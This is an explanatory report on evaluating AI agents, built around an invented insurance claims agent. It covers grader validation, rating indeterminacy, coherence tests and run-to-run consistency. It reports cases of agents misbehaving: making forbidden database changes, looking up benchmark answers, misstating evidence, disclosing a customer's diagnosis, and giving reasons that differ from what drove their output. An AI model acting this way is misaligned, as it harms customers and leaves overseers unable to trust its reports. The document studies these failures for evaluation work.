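The same thing could happen with "medically inadvisable". Doctors might read it as a risk to the patient's health, and claims handlers as something a doctor has to put in writing. The insurer should therefore choose panel members who could legitimately make the decision, and record each person's role next to their vote.

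But some of the disagreement in that study did not reflect considered views. The experts also rated how well each person functioned, and those ratings had no significant association with their decisions about support. If a panel member's judgments are inconsistent with each other, their vote is a weak standard for judging anyone else's decisions.

The insurer can partly separate error from information by going back to the panel. It can show handlers the same file again a few weeks later, with the names changed. If a handler who voted to deny now votes to pay, the first vote is weak evidence of what the policy means. The insurer can also let the handlers read each other's reasons after they have voted. Some will notice a sentence they missed and change their minds, and the disagreement that remains is probably about the rule or values.

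The insurer should keep the panel's separate votes as evidence when it writes its policy, because that remaining disagreement shows where the wording is unclear. But it should still choose one policy to apply when deciding claims. Two customers with identical files shouldn't get different results because their handlers have different philosophies, or because an agent assessed their claims in separate runs.

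### When several answers are valid

A vote records only the decision each person likes best. Suppose ten handlers split evenly between paying and asking for a letter. That split could mean that each handler thinks only their own choice is right, so half the panel would object whichever the agent chose. It could also mean that all ten think both are fine and picked one more or less at random, so nobody would object.

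In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in ratings of AI output. They use the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a person could reasonably give an item more than one rating. They propose that each rater mark every rating they consider reasonable, called a response set, instead of being forced to choose one.

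Evaluators usually check a model grader, a language model that grades an agent's runs, by comparing its ratings with people's. When several ratings are reasonable, people and models may choose different ones, so a grader's agreement with people can make it look better or worse than it is. Across 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models, the usual checks selected graders that performed as much as 31% worse than those selected using response sets.

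Guerdan and colleagues also separate three reasons why ratings vary. People can interpret the item differently, make careless mistakes, or see several reasonable answers and have to pick one. Response sets remove only the third, so the insurer would still need to repeat some cases to find the careless mistakes.

For the claims test, the insurer can ask each handler what they would do and which other decisions they would accept from a colleague. The table gives invented answers for the panel of ten.

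| Decision | Would do it | Would accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a fuller letter | 6 | 10 |
| Pay | 3 | 7 |
| Deny | 1 | 2 |
| Refer to a person | 0 | 8 |

None of the ten handlers chose to refer the claim, so an agent that referred it would earn no credit under script concordance scoring. Yet eight of them would accept a referral. They may have chosen otherwise only because they were confident they could deal with the claim themselves, and an agent shouldn't lose marks for being more careful.

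The second column is a better basis for an acceptable set than the first, but the evaluators still have to choose a cutoff. Guerdan and colleagues describe such cutoffs as a policy decision. A simple majority would accept everything except denial. Requiring eight of the ten would also exclude payment, and the claims agent would drop from 16 passes to 5. If the insurer chooses a high cutoff because wrong payments are expensive, it should say so in the test's documentation.

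Sometimes it is better to fix the case or the rule. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes an instruction that lacks context from one that relies on a poorly defined concept. More context could settle the first kind of problem, but more medical evidence would not define "medically inadvisable". If the insurer's policy required a doctor to advise against the journey in writing, much of the disagreement over this claim would disappear.

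### Checking the reasons and the evidence

Two runs can make the same acceptable decision for different reasons. Suppose that in 4 of the 11 runs where it pays, the claims agent writes that the doctor advised against travel, when the doctor's note only recommends rest. If the insurer requires both an acceptable decision and an accurate account of the evidence, those 4 runs fail and the total drops from 16 passes to 12.

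A rubric for this case could check whether the agent:

- opened the doctor's note
- reported its wording accurately
- noticed that it doesn't mention travel
- applied the right clause of the policy
- avoided irrelevant facts, such as how politely the customer wrote

The rubric should also deduct points for false statements, because otherwise an agent could score well by listing every consideration it can think of. It should accept different lines of reasoning, because if it requires the reasoning of the six handlers who would ask for a letter, it will fail sound arguments for paying.

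The main limitation is that the agent's written reasons may not be its real ones. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) notes that several studies have found differences between a model's stated reasoning and the process that drives its output. Part of the rubric avoids this problem because the log shows whether the agent opened the note, and anyone can compare a quotation with the original. To find out whether the note affected the decision, the insurer has to change the note and see whether the decision changes, as in the paired cases.

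### Coherence without an answer key

Recruiting a panel takes time, and its members may disagree so much that their votes provide little basis for a standard. Coherence tests need neither a panel nor an answer key, because they only check whether the agent's choices are consistent with each other.

Suppose the insurer has one investigator free and repeatedly asks the agent which of two claims looks more suspicious. The agent picks claim A over B, B over C, and C over A. No ranking of the three is consistent with those answers, so the claim the insurer investigates will depend on which pair it asks about. Choices are transitive if an agent that picks A over B and B over C also picks A over C.

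In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested five models for transitivity in moral choices. They used seven principles, including physical care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity, which make 21 pairs. In each question, a model read two one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing, each violating a different principle, and replied with the number of the worse one. The descriptions came from an earlier study in which people had rated their seriousness. The researchers arranged them into six versions of the 21 pairs, from the most to the least serious violations, and presented each version in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all.

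A model can answer the same question differently across runs, so the researchers read the probabilities it assigned to "1" and "2" instead of collecting repeated answers. They then checked each set against three definitions of transitive choice. Here P(x, y) is the probability that the model judges violating principle x to be worse than violating principle y.

| Definition | What it requires | Sets that passed |
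|---|---|---|
| Weak utility | One ranking exists, and P(x, y) is at least 0.5 whenever x ranks above y | 36 of 60 |
| High certainty | The same, but with a probability of at least 0.9 | 8 of 60 |
| Random utility | The choices could come from switching at random between several rankings, each of them transitive | 13 of 60 |

Under random utility, P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) cannot exceed 1. Suppose a model always judges x worse than y and y worse than z, but judges x worse than z only half the time. The expression then equals 1.5, so no mixture of rankings could produce those choices, although they satisfy weak utility.

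GPT-5.2 did best, meeting the weak standard in 10 of its 12 sets and the strict standard in 6. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 did not meet the strict standard in any set.

Swapping the two descriptions changed the ranking, or how the choices broke transitivity, in 26 of 30 comparisons. For Grok 4.1 Fast, the swap moved physical care from the worst violation to the second least bad in one set.

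Averaging hid these problems. When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a stable ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last, as most people rank them. But the averaged rankings matched none of the individual sets. The insurer should therefore look for cycles within each set of choices before averaging the sets.

An important limitation of the study is that the researchers needed first-token probabilities, so they ran every model with reasoning turned off and left out Claude, which doesn't provide them. Most agents now reason before answering, which may make them more coherent.

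Another test uses expected utility, which is the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability and added up. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, measures how closely an agent's choices follow the expected utilities implied by its own beliefs and values. The probability of choosing option r is:

P(r) = exp(α η_r) / Σ_s exp(α η_s)

Here η_r is the expected utility of option r, and α is the agent's sensitivity to it. The formula has the same form as the one for token probabilities, with α in place of 1/T. When α is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as α grows, it chooses the best option more reliably. If two options have expected utilities of 0.7 and 0.5, the agent picks the better one 88% of the time when α is 10 and 98% of the time when α is 20.

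Helzner tried the method on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both old models. In one task, the models read two to four insurance claims and chose which to send for investigation. In the other, they chose between gambles, some with unknown odds. Each model made about 300 choices at each of five temperatures. Helzner found a systematic difference in α between temperatures in two of the four combinations of model and task. The results for the other two were inconclusive.

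The insurance task had no answer key, and Helzner argues that building one would have been costly and sensitive to the choice of experts. But the method estimates α by fitting a statistical model, so the result depends on that model's assumptions. It can be used to compare the same agent under different settings, but not to show that an agent is rational. The choices also revealed little about what the models believed or valued, so the insurer couldn't tell from a low α what to fix.

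Coherence can also apply to what an agent writes. In *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum asked three small models differently worded questions about the same moral scenario, had them answer from one school of ethics at a time, and translated the answers into formal logic. The rate of contradiction between answers ranged from negligible to 78%, depending on the school and the scenario. The insurer could use the same method to check whether its agent explains the medical evidence rule consistently to different customers.

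Incoherent choices are good evidence that something is wrong with an agent, but passing all of these tests isn't evidence that it has good values. An agent that ranks every claim by the customer's age, and always treats the oldest customer's claim as the most suspicious, makes perfectly transitive choices that are also discriminatory.

A panel's majority preferences can also be inconsistent, even when each member's ranking is consistent. Suppose three handlers rank three claims ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. An agent that followed the majority on every pair would fail a transitivity test, so the insurer shouldn't expect one agent to match the majority and be transitive on every case.

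### Weighing the consequences

Pass rates count every failure equally. Suppose the claims agent wrongly denies the claim in 4 of 20 runs, while another agent makes one mistake in 20 runs, emailing a customer's diagnosis to her sister. The second agent has the better pass rate, 19 of 20 against 16, even though its mistake can't be undone and a wrongly denied customer can appeal.

A severity score gives each kind of mistake a weight. If a wrongful denial counts for 3 points and the disclosure for 30, the first agent has 12 points and the second has 30. If the disclosure counts for 10, the second agent looks better again. The weights are value judgments, so the insurer should fix them before seeing the runs and report how the result changes under other plausible weights. It should also keep reporting forbidden actions separately, because a serious disclosure could barely change an average over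 thousands of routine claims.

Severity can also explain why competent people disagree about the same facts. Let p be the probability that the customer's claim is valid. Considering only payment and denial, the better choice is to pay when:

p > cost of a wrong payment / (cost of a wrong payment + cost of a wrong denial)

Suppose two handlers both put p at 40%, and both count a wrong payment as an $1,800 loss. One thinks a wrong denial is equally bad, so that handler's threshold for paying is 50%, and they deny the claim. The other includes the distress and the likely complaint, and puts the cost of a wrong denial at $5,400. That lowers the threshold to 25%, so that handler pays. More medical evidence might change p, but it wouldn't settle how much a wrong denial matters, which the company has to decide.

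Evaluators also have to judge consequences by what the agent could have known. Helzner points out that a good outcome can follow a bad decision, because the outcome depends partly on luck. If the agent pays without reading the doctor's note and a later letter happens to support the claim, the customer got the right result, but the agent would have paid regardless of what was in the note. The severity score should therefore reflect the harm foreseeable from the file, including whether anyone could have stopped or reversed the action.

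## Grading the runs and checking the graders

Once the insurer has a standard for each case, it has to apply those standards to hundreds of runs. For each run, it grades the final state of the claim, the actions the agent took, and the reasons the agent gave.

| What to grade | Question for the claims agent | Suitable grader |
|---|---|---|
| Final state | Did the claims database record a payment, and for how much? | Software |
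| Actions | Did the agent open the doctor's note? Did it email the customer's sister? | Software for the log, a model or a person for what the email revealed |
| Reasons | Did it describe the note accurately and apply the right clause? | A model grader that people have checked |

Anthropic describes software checks as fast, cheap and reproducible, but says they can fail an agent for a valid solution the test writer didn't expect. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. The airline might not have welcomed the loophole, so a person should read a sample of the failures. Model graders can handle free text, but their verdicts vary and need checking against expert judgment. Experts are the most trusted graders, but they are too slow and expensive to read every run.

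### Four evaluators, 2,160 runs

The choice of grader can change the conclusion of a test. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran two customer-service agents, built on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, on 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks. The tasks came from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and can change a company's database. Each agent attempted each task three times under each of four safeguard settings, for a total of 2,160 runs. Four evaluators scored every run:

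- the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database and the required actions with a correct answer
- a model grader (GPT-4.1 mini) that reads the conversation and the tool calls
- the same model grader with the company's policy document added
- a software rule that checks only whether the task called for a change to the database and whether one happened

Without the policy, the model grader agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of the runs. The grader was consistently lenient, passing 929 of the 1,007 runs that the benchmark failed and failing only 17 that the benchmark passed. Random variation in the grader can't explain the disagreement, because when it graded each run twice, its two verdicts matched 98.2% of the time.

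To find out which evaluator was right, two people labelled 120 of the runs without seeing any evaluator's verdict. They judged separately whether the agent had handled the request correctly, followed the policy, and made the right decision about changing the database. They found 53 wrong decisions about the database. In 11 of these, the agent made a change it should have refused, such as cancelling a reservation when the policy did not allow it.

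Im also tried a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the labelled runs. The first column of figures is weighted to represent all 2,160 runs, and the others are counts from the labelled sample.

| Evaluator | Agreed with people on whether the agent handled the request correctly | Wrong database decisions caught (of 53) | Forbidden changes missed (of 11) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
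| Benchmark's own scoring | 81.8% | 40 | 0 | 9 |
| Software rule | 76.6% | 24 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60.4% | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 61.5% | 7 | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 34 | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58.0% | 51 | 0 | 40 |

The weaker model grader missed nearly all the forbidden changes, and giving it the policy didn't help. The stronger model caught every forbidden change when it had the policy, but it also failed 40 of the 55 runs in which the agent had done everything right.

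The software rule caught all 11 forbidden changes without using a model, but it missed 29 other wrong decisions. In 25 of those, the task called for a change and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. A rule like this would let the insurer catch a payment on a claim that the agent should have denied, but not a payment of the wrong amount.

None of the four evaluators was good at judging whether the agent had followed the policy. They agreed with people on 59.5% to 67.2% of runs, less than the 68.8% they would have reached by answering "compliant" every time. The two people also found this question the hardest. They agreed with each other on 65% of runs at first and 74% after they clarified the criterion.

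The agents made forbidden changes in 11.1% of runs without the safeguards, and adding the safeguards didn't significantly reduce that rate. A model's check can also fail because the model is missing information. In one run, a model that checked the agent's actions rejected a legitimate order change five times because it couldn't confirm the order's status. The status was in the database's reply, but the software had cut the reply off after 800 characters. The insurer should therefore check what its grader receives, because a grader that sees only the first page of a medical report can't judge how the agent used the second page.

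The exact percentages may not carry over to other agents. The study covered two kinds of customer service and used graders from one company, and Im and one colleague labelled the runs. Eleven forbidden changes is also a small sample.

### Why a repeatable grader can be wrong

A grader can give consistent scores and still be wrong, because it may make the same mistake every time. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, found that model graders gave precise scores that were biased in a direction specific to each grader. Grading an essay more times made the estimated score more precise but did not correct the bias.

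*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how repeatable two model graders were. In the paper's benchmark, agents write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, and a model grader checks each submission against criteria that scientists helped to write. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each graded the same 52 submissions four times. The table shows how often all four gradings matched.

| What matched across four gradings | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
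|---|---|---|
| Rating on a criterion about the research | 89.7% | 94.9% |
| Rating on a criterion about honesty | 87.6% | 92.7% |
| Overall grade | 86.5% | 57.7% |

Claude was more consistent on individual criteria but much less consistent on the overall grade. A submission passes each part of the assessment only if it meets every criterion in that part. Changing the rating on one criterion therefore makes no difference if the submission clearly fails another, but it can change the result if the submission meets all the others. The researchers suggest that Claude more often changed its ratings on the criteria that decided the result.

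The insurer would see the same effect with its five-part rubric for the doctor's note. Suppose a run clearly meets four criteria, and the fifth requires the agent to report the note's wording accurately. The agent wrote that the doctor "told her to stay at home", but the note only recommended rest. If the run passes this criterion in one grading and fails it in the next, the two gradings agree on four of the five criteria but disagree on whether the run passes overall. Even if a grader correctly passes each criterion 98% of the time, independently of the others, it will pass a fully correct run only about 90% of the time (0.98^5).

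GPT-6 Astra's four gradings also agreed perfectly on whether each submission was both honest and complete, but only because the model never passed any of the 52 submissions on both criteria. This agreement therefore doesn't show that it can tell which submissions meet both.

Lee, Kim and colleagues compared the automated grading with the scientists' own criticisms of a sample of submissions. The grading matched all 41 of the scientists' judgments about whether a submission had achieved its goal. Among the criticisms that the grading criteria covered, it matched 83% of those about major weaknesses and 64% of those about scientific quality and impact. So a grader that matches experts on specific requirements may not be able to judge overall merit.

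### How to validate a model grader

The insurer first needs a set of runs that experts have labelled without knowing the grader's verdict or which version of the agent produced each run. The set should include every kind of decision and enough bad runs to show whether the grader catches them. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a study of agents that users falsely accuse of mistakes, describes a suitable procedure. The researchers finalize the definitions before choosing the runs. Two experts then label each run separately and quote the message or tool call that supports each label. A third expert settles disagreements after reading both explanations, and the researchers keep a record of the original labels.

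Developers can then adjust the grader to match the labels. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) keep the standards fixed at this stage so that nobody can improve the grader's score by changing what counts as a good answer. The insurer should also keep some labelled runs out of the tuning and use them for the final check.

Next, the grader should be compared with the experts on each criterion. Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, had a model grader choose the better of two automatically written evaluations. It picked the same overall winner as most experts in 39 of 40 comparisons, but its match rate on individual criteria ranged from 50% to 97.5%.

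Simple agreement can also be misleading when most runs are good. If 95% of runs are good, a grader that passes everything agrees with the experts 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa adjusts for the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

This grader's kappa would be 0. In Im's study, the two people agreed on policy in 74% of runs, but their kappa was only 0.31 because both called most runs compliant and would have agreed on about 63% by chance.

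The insurer should also report how often the grader accepts bad work and how often it rejects good work, because the two mistakes have different consequences. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on short science answers with known errors. The model gave credit for 10.4% of the points that answers lacked but denied credit for only 0.1% of the points they contained. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so rewriting a few items might have prevented many of the errors.

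Grading the same runs several times shows how much the verdicts vary at random. The insurer should also reword the grader's instructions, since a grader whose verdicts are stable with one wording can give different verdicts with another. A reliability statistic that needs no labels can't replace the expert labels. Zhu found that one such statistic was almost the same for a grader's verdicts (0.522) as for perfectly correct ones (0.523).

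A second grader should come from a different model family, because related models can share mistakes. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) used four main graders to find the step where an agent went wrong, but concluded that the four amounted to two sets of biases, not four independent opinions. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of phone agents, combined several of these checks. Its grader matched human labels on 95.7% of criteria, and a second grader, Gemini 3.7 Flash, matched the first on 95.9%. However, only one person labelled each run, so the results don't show how often people would have disagreed.

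Finally, the insurer should log every item the experts couldn't decide, and why. If many entries concern the same criterion, that criterion probably needs rewriting.

### Correcting for grader error

If the insurer knows how often its grader makes each kind of mistake, it can correct the overall result. Suppose the grader flags 12% of runs as bad, and the expert labels show that it catches 80% of bad runs and clears 95% of good ones. (These figures are invented.) The flagged runs include bad runs that the grader caught and good runs that it flagged by mistake. If θ is the true share of bad runs, then:

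0.12 = 0.80θ + 0.05(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives:

θ = (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.07 / 0.75 ≈ 9.3%

In 1,000 runs, about 93 would be bad. The grader would catch 75 of them and wrongly flag 45 good runs, for a total of 120 flags. The correction changes the estimated rate, but it doesn't identify which 45 flags are wrong.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this correction and show how to calculate its uncertainty. Let f be the share of runs flagged, s the share of bad runs caught, and c the share of good runs cleared. With n test runs, and with m_bad and m_good runs labelled by experts, the standard error is approximately:

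√[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − θ)² c(1 − c)/m_good + θ² s(1 − s)/m_bad] / (s + c − 1)

With 1,000 test runs and 100 labelled runs of each kind, the estimate is 9.3% plus or minus 5.9 percentage points, at 95% confidence. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only 100 labelled good runs. Labelling 400 would reduce the margin to about 3.9 points.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The expert labels are correct.
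- The grader makes mistakes at the same rates on the test runs as on the labelled runs.
- The grader does better than chance, so that s + c is greater than 1.
- The runs are independent. Repeated runs of one case aren't, so the true margin is wider unless the insurer calculates it by resampling whole cases.

The second assumption often fails when the insurer changes the agent. Suppose a new version writes more persuasive explanations, and the grader now catches only 50% of its bad runs. If the grader still flags 12% of runs, the true rate of bad runs is 0.07/0.45, or about 15.6%, but calculating it with the old error rates would give 9.3%.

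*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a real comparison of two models on biology questions in which the graders judged one model's answers much more accurately than the other's. Using the same grader error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. The insurer should therefore label some runs from each version of the agent.

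The correction also fails when the grader misses too many failures. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions, a model grader recognized only about a fifth of the failure patterns. It flagged nothing in one batch, so no formula could recover the true rate there. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within their permitted limits, counts the violations that software can confirm and uses a model grader only for the remaining runs. It uses the corrected rate as a check on its main result, and the insurer could do the same.

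### Separating the grader's variation from the agent's

When two runs of the same case get different verdicts, either the agent or the grader may have changed. To tell which, the insurer should save each run and grade the saved copy several times.

Suppose the insurer grades 20 saved runs four times each. Twelve pass every time, four fail every time, and four pass twice and fail twice. The verdicts on those last four vary because of the grader, since the runs didn't change. If the insurer had graded each run only once, it could have mistaken the grader's inconsistency for inconsistency in the agent.

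Repeated grading by the same grader doesn't reveal that grader's constant bias, but adding a different grader might. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) found that scores varied about 13 times as much between graders as between repeated gradings by the same one. It recommended adding different graders instead of more repeats. *CyclicJudge* (2026) also found that differences in graders' severity remained a major source of variation after separating out the effects of the task and the agent's repeated attempts.

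The insurer should use the same grader, with the same instructions, when it compares two versions of the agent. If it has to replace the grader, it should regrade the saved runs with the new one. Otherwise, a stricter grader could make an unchanged agent appear to get worse.

### When to leave a verdict unresolved

Forcing every item to pass or fail can hide a problem with the test. The insurer should mark an item unresolved if the log lacks the necessary evidence, the criterion doesn't cover what happened, or the experts still disagree after reading each other's reasons. But if several decisions are reasonable and the acceptable set includes them all, the run should pass.

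A tie between repeated gradings is a good reason to ask a person, but researchers often use a fixed rule instead. Im counted a tie as a pass, while Lee, Kim and colleagues counted a two-to-two tie as a failure. Im's rule made little difference because only about 2% of runs were tied, but ties could be much more common on ambiguous cases.

The insurer should report unresolved runs separately and show how much they could change the result. If 150 of 200 runs pass, 38 fail and 12 are unresolved, the pass rate lies between 75% and 81%. Leaving out the unresolved runs would give a single figure of 80%, close to the top of that range. If it is unclear whether the agent took a forbidden action, such as revealing a diagnosis, the insurer should treat the run as a possible violation until a person has investigated.

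## Repeating the runs and measuring consistency

The claims agent runs only once for each customer, so the insurer needs to know how much the decision depends on chance. In the 20 invented runs of the doctor's-note case, the agent paid 11 times, requested a letter 5 times and denied the claim 4 times, which gives a first estimate. If only denial is unacceptable, 16 of the runs pass.

### Measuring one case

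Two common measures describe what happens over several runs. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The evaluators don't know p, only that 80% of the runs passed. Using 0.8 for p in the second formula gives 33% for five runs, but this method overestimates pass^k on average. A better method is to count the sets of five runs that all passed. Of the 15,504 ways to choose 5 of the 20 runs, 4,368 contain only passing runs, so the estimate of pass^5 is 4,368 / 15,504, or 28%. Only four runs failed, so every set of five contains at least one passing run, and the estimate of pass@5 is 100%.

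Pass^k suits claims handling better than pass@k does, because every customer has to live with the decision they get. Pass@k suits work where someone can check several attempts and keep the best, such as writing a program that has automatic tests. The insurer can choose k to match the workload. For a 90% chance that 100 decisions in a row are all acceptable, the agent would need to pass 99.9% of the time.

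Twenty runs also leave a lot of uncertainty about p. The Wilson interval is a standard margin of error for a proportion p̂ observed in n runs:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

If an agent passes 16 of 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval (z = 1.96) for its pass rate is 58% to 92%. At a 58% pass rate, the agent would make five acceptable decisions in a row 7% of the time, and at 92% it would do so 66% of the time.

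These figures count payment and a request for a letter as equally good, so they don't show whether two customers would get the same decision. Two other measures show this. The first is the share of runs that end in the most common decision, which is 11/20, or 55%. The second is pairwise agreement, the chance that two different runs, chosen at random, end in the same decision. The 20 runs form 190 pairs. Both runs end in payment in 55 pairs, in a request for a letter in 10, and in denial in 6, so pairwise agreement is 71/190, or 37%.

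When there are few runs, pairwise agreement is a better measure of consistency than the share of runs that produced the most common decision. If an agent chose at random among four decisions, pairs of its runs would agree 25% of the time on average, however many runs the evaluators did. But in five runs at least one decision must occur twice, so the most common decision would have a share of at least 40%.

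### Measuring several cases

The intraclass correlation is the share of variation in results that comes from differences between cases, not between runs of one case. Suppose the insurer runs four cases 20 times each, with these invented results:

| Case | Runs that passed | Pass rate p | Variation between runs, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor recommends rest | 16 | 80% | 0.16 |
| Letter forbids travel on the departure date | 20 | 100% | 0 |
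| Two letters give different dates | 14 | 70% | 0.21 |
| Sister asks why the insurer denied the claim | 2 | 10% | 0.09 |

The average variation between runs is 0.115. The average pass rate is 65%, and the variance of the four pass rates around it is 0.1125. The intraclass correlation is therefore 0.1125 / (0.1125 + 0.115), or about 0.5. (This treats the observed pass rates as exact. Statistical software makes a small correction.)

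A high intraclass correlation means the case largely determines the result, but a low one doesn't always mean the agent is erratic. If an agent passed each case 95% of the time, the correlation would be 0 because the cases wouldn't differ in pass rate, yet two runs of the same case would get the same verdict about 90% of the time. The insurer should therefore report pairwise agreement alongside the correlation.

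### How consistent tested agents have been

Rabanser and colleagues ran one of the broadest studies of consistency. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning, and tasks from the airline part of τ-bench, in which an agent deals with a simulated customer. The study used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

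Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers set the temperature to 0 where they could, though reasoning models kept their default settings. They measured three kinds of consistency:

- Outcome consistency is whether the agent succeeds every time or fails every time.
- Trajectory consistency is whether it takes the same actions, and whether it takes them in the same order.
- Resource consistency is whether it uses similar amounts of time, money and computation.

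An agent can take the same actions in a different order from one run to the next. Suppose it opens the doctor's note, checks the policy and pays in one run, but checks the policy, opens the note and pays in another. Both runs used each action equally often, so they score the full 1 for the mix of actions. Turning one sequence into the other means changing two of the three steps, so the score for order is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33.

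The agents were better at repeating the same mix of actions than the same order. Outcome consistency was also low, and agents that could solve a task often failed on some runs. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Some agents were more consistent on harder GAIA tasks, which is possible because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent.

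The researchers tested only one harness per benchmark. Both benchmarks have answer keys, so the results show how often agents repeat a success or failure, but not how often they would repeat a decision on a disputed claim.

### The mistake in the consistency formula

The researchers also publish their results on a dashboard. According to Princeton's *Methodology*, which describes the original calculation, the score for a task with K runs and an observed success rate p̂ was:

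consistency = 1 − s² / [p̂(1 − p̂)]

Here s² is the sample variance of the results. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) The software then replaced any score below 0 with 0. For results that are either pass or fail, the sample variance is:

s² = K/(K − 1) × p̂(1 − p̂)

The success rate cancels out of the formula, so with five runs, any task with mixed results scores 1 − 5/4 = −0.25, which the software sets to 0. A task on which all five runs agree has no variance and scores 1. The average over all tasks is therefore just the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed.

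The published figures fit this explanation. Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives scores from 0.31 to 0.77 for 13 agents, and each score is a whole number of tasks divided by 26. The most consistent agent got the same result every time on 20 tasks, and the least consistent on 8. An agent with 32% accuracy was consistent on 18 tasks, five more than an agent with 79% accuracy.

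The June 2026 version of the paper corrects the formula to (2p̂ − 1)² after four readers reported the mistake. The table compares the two formulas for five runs.

| Runs that succeeded | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0 | 0.04 |

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* attributes the mistake to using the sample variance instead of the population variance, p̂(1 − p̂). But that change alone would have given every task with both successes and failures a score of exactly 0. The new formula works because it also divides by 0.25, the largest variance any success rate can produce.

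The new score still depends on the number of runs. An agent that succeeds half the time at random should score 0, but its expected score is 0.20 with five runs and 0.33 with three. Pairwise agreement avoids this bias. If A is the share of pairs of runs with the same pass or fail result, 2A − 1 measures the same thing as the new score and is right on average for any number of runs.

Some of the dashboard's agents seem to have had fewer runs than the paper describes. The table uses Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Their accuracy and consistency figures all fit three runs per task, not five. The last column follows from the consistency scores if each task had three runs.

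| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency (new formula) | Tasks on which all runs agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 21 of 26 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 20 of 26 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.761 | 19 of 26 |

GPT-5.5 was almost four times as accurate as Claude 3 Haiku but was unanimous on only two more tasks. Haiku succeeded in only 16 of 78 runs, so it must have failed every time on at least 16 of its 19 unanimous tasks.

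Outcome consistency scores on the updated dashboard range from 0.55 to 0.87 across both benchmarks. Princeton reports that the newest models were much more accurate than earlier ones but only slightly more reliable on τ-bench. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Reliability here combines consistency, how well the agent's confidence predicts success, and how well the agent copes with changes to the task.

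The researchers also found that agents could look up GAIA's answers. Some files the agents could open contained them, and many agents went straight to websites that hosted copies. The researchers have since blocked these routes. An agent that looks up the answer can be perfectly consistent without using any judgment, so the insurer should check the logs of unanimous cases as well as mixed ones.

### Newer models on everyday tasks

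More recent models are also inconsistent. In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant when the saved records conflict. They ran the models in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts per task in each setup. One model didn't run in one harness, which left 59 model-harness pairs and 53,100 runs.

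| | One run passes | At least one of three passes | All three pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, the highest-scoring model | 62.5% | 75.1% | 48.8% |
| Average of the 59 combinations | 44.4% | 61.2% | 28.2% |

GPT-6 Astra passed all three attempts 48.8% of the time and failed all three 24.9% of the time. The remaining 26.3% of the time, it passed some attempts and failed others. This inconsistency is hard to see in the overall pass rate because gains on some tasks cancel losses on others. For the typical combination, the standard deviation of the overall pass rate across the three attempts was only 2 percentage points.

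The figures also show how much success rates differ between tasks. If every task had a 62.5% chance of success on each run, GPT-6 Astra would pass all three attempts only 24% of the time and at least one 95% of the time. The actual figures imply an intraclass correlation of about 0.63. Raising the overall pass rate to the power k can therefore give a badly wrong estimate of pass^k, so an evaluator should calculate pass^k for each case and then average the results.

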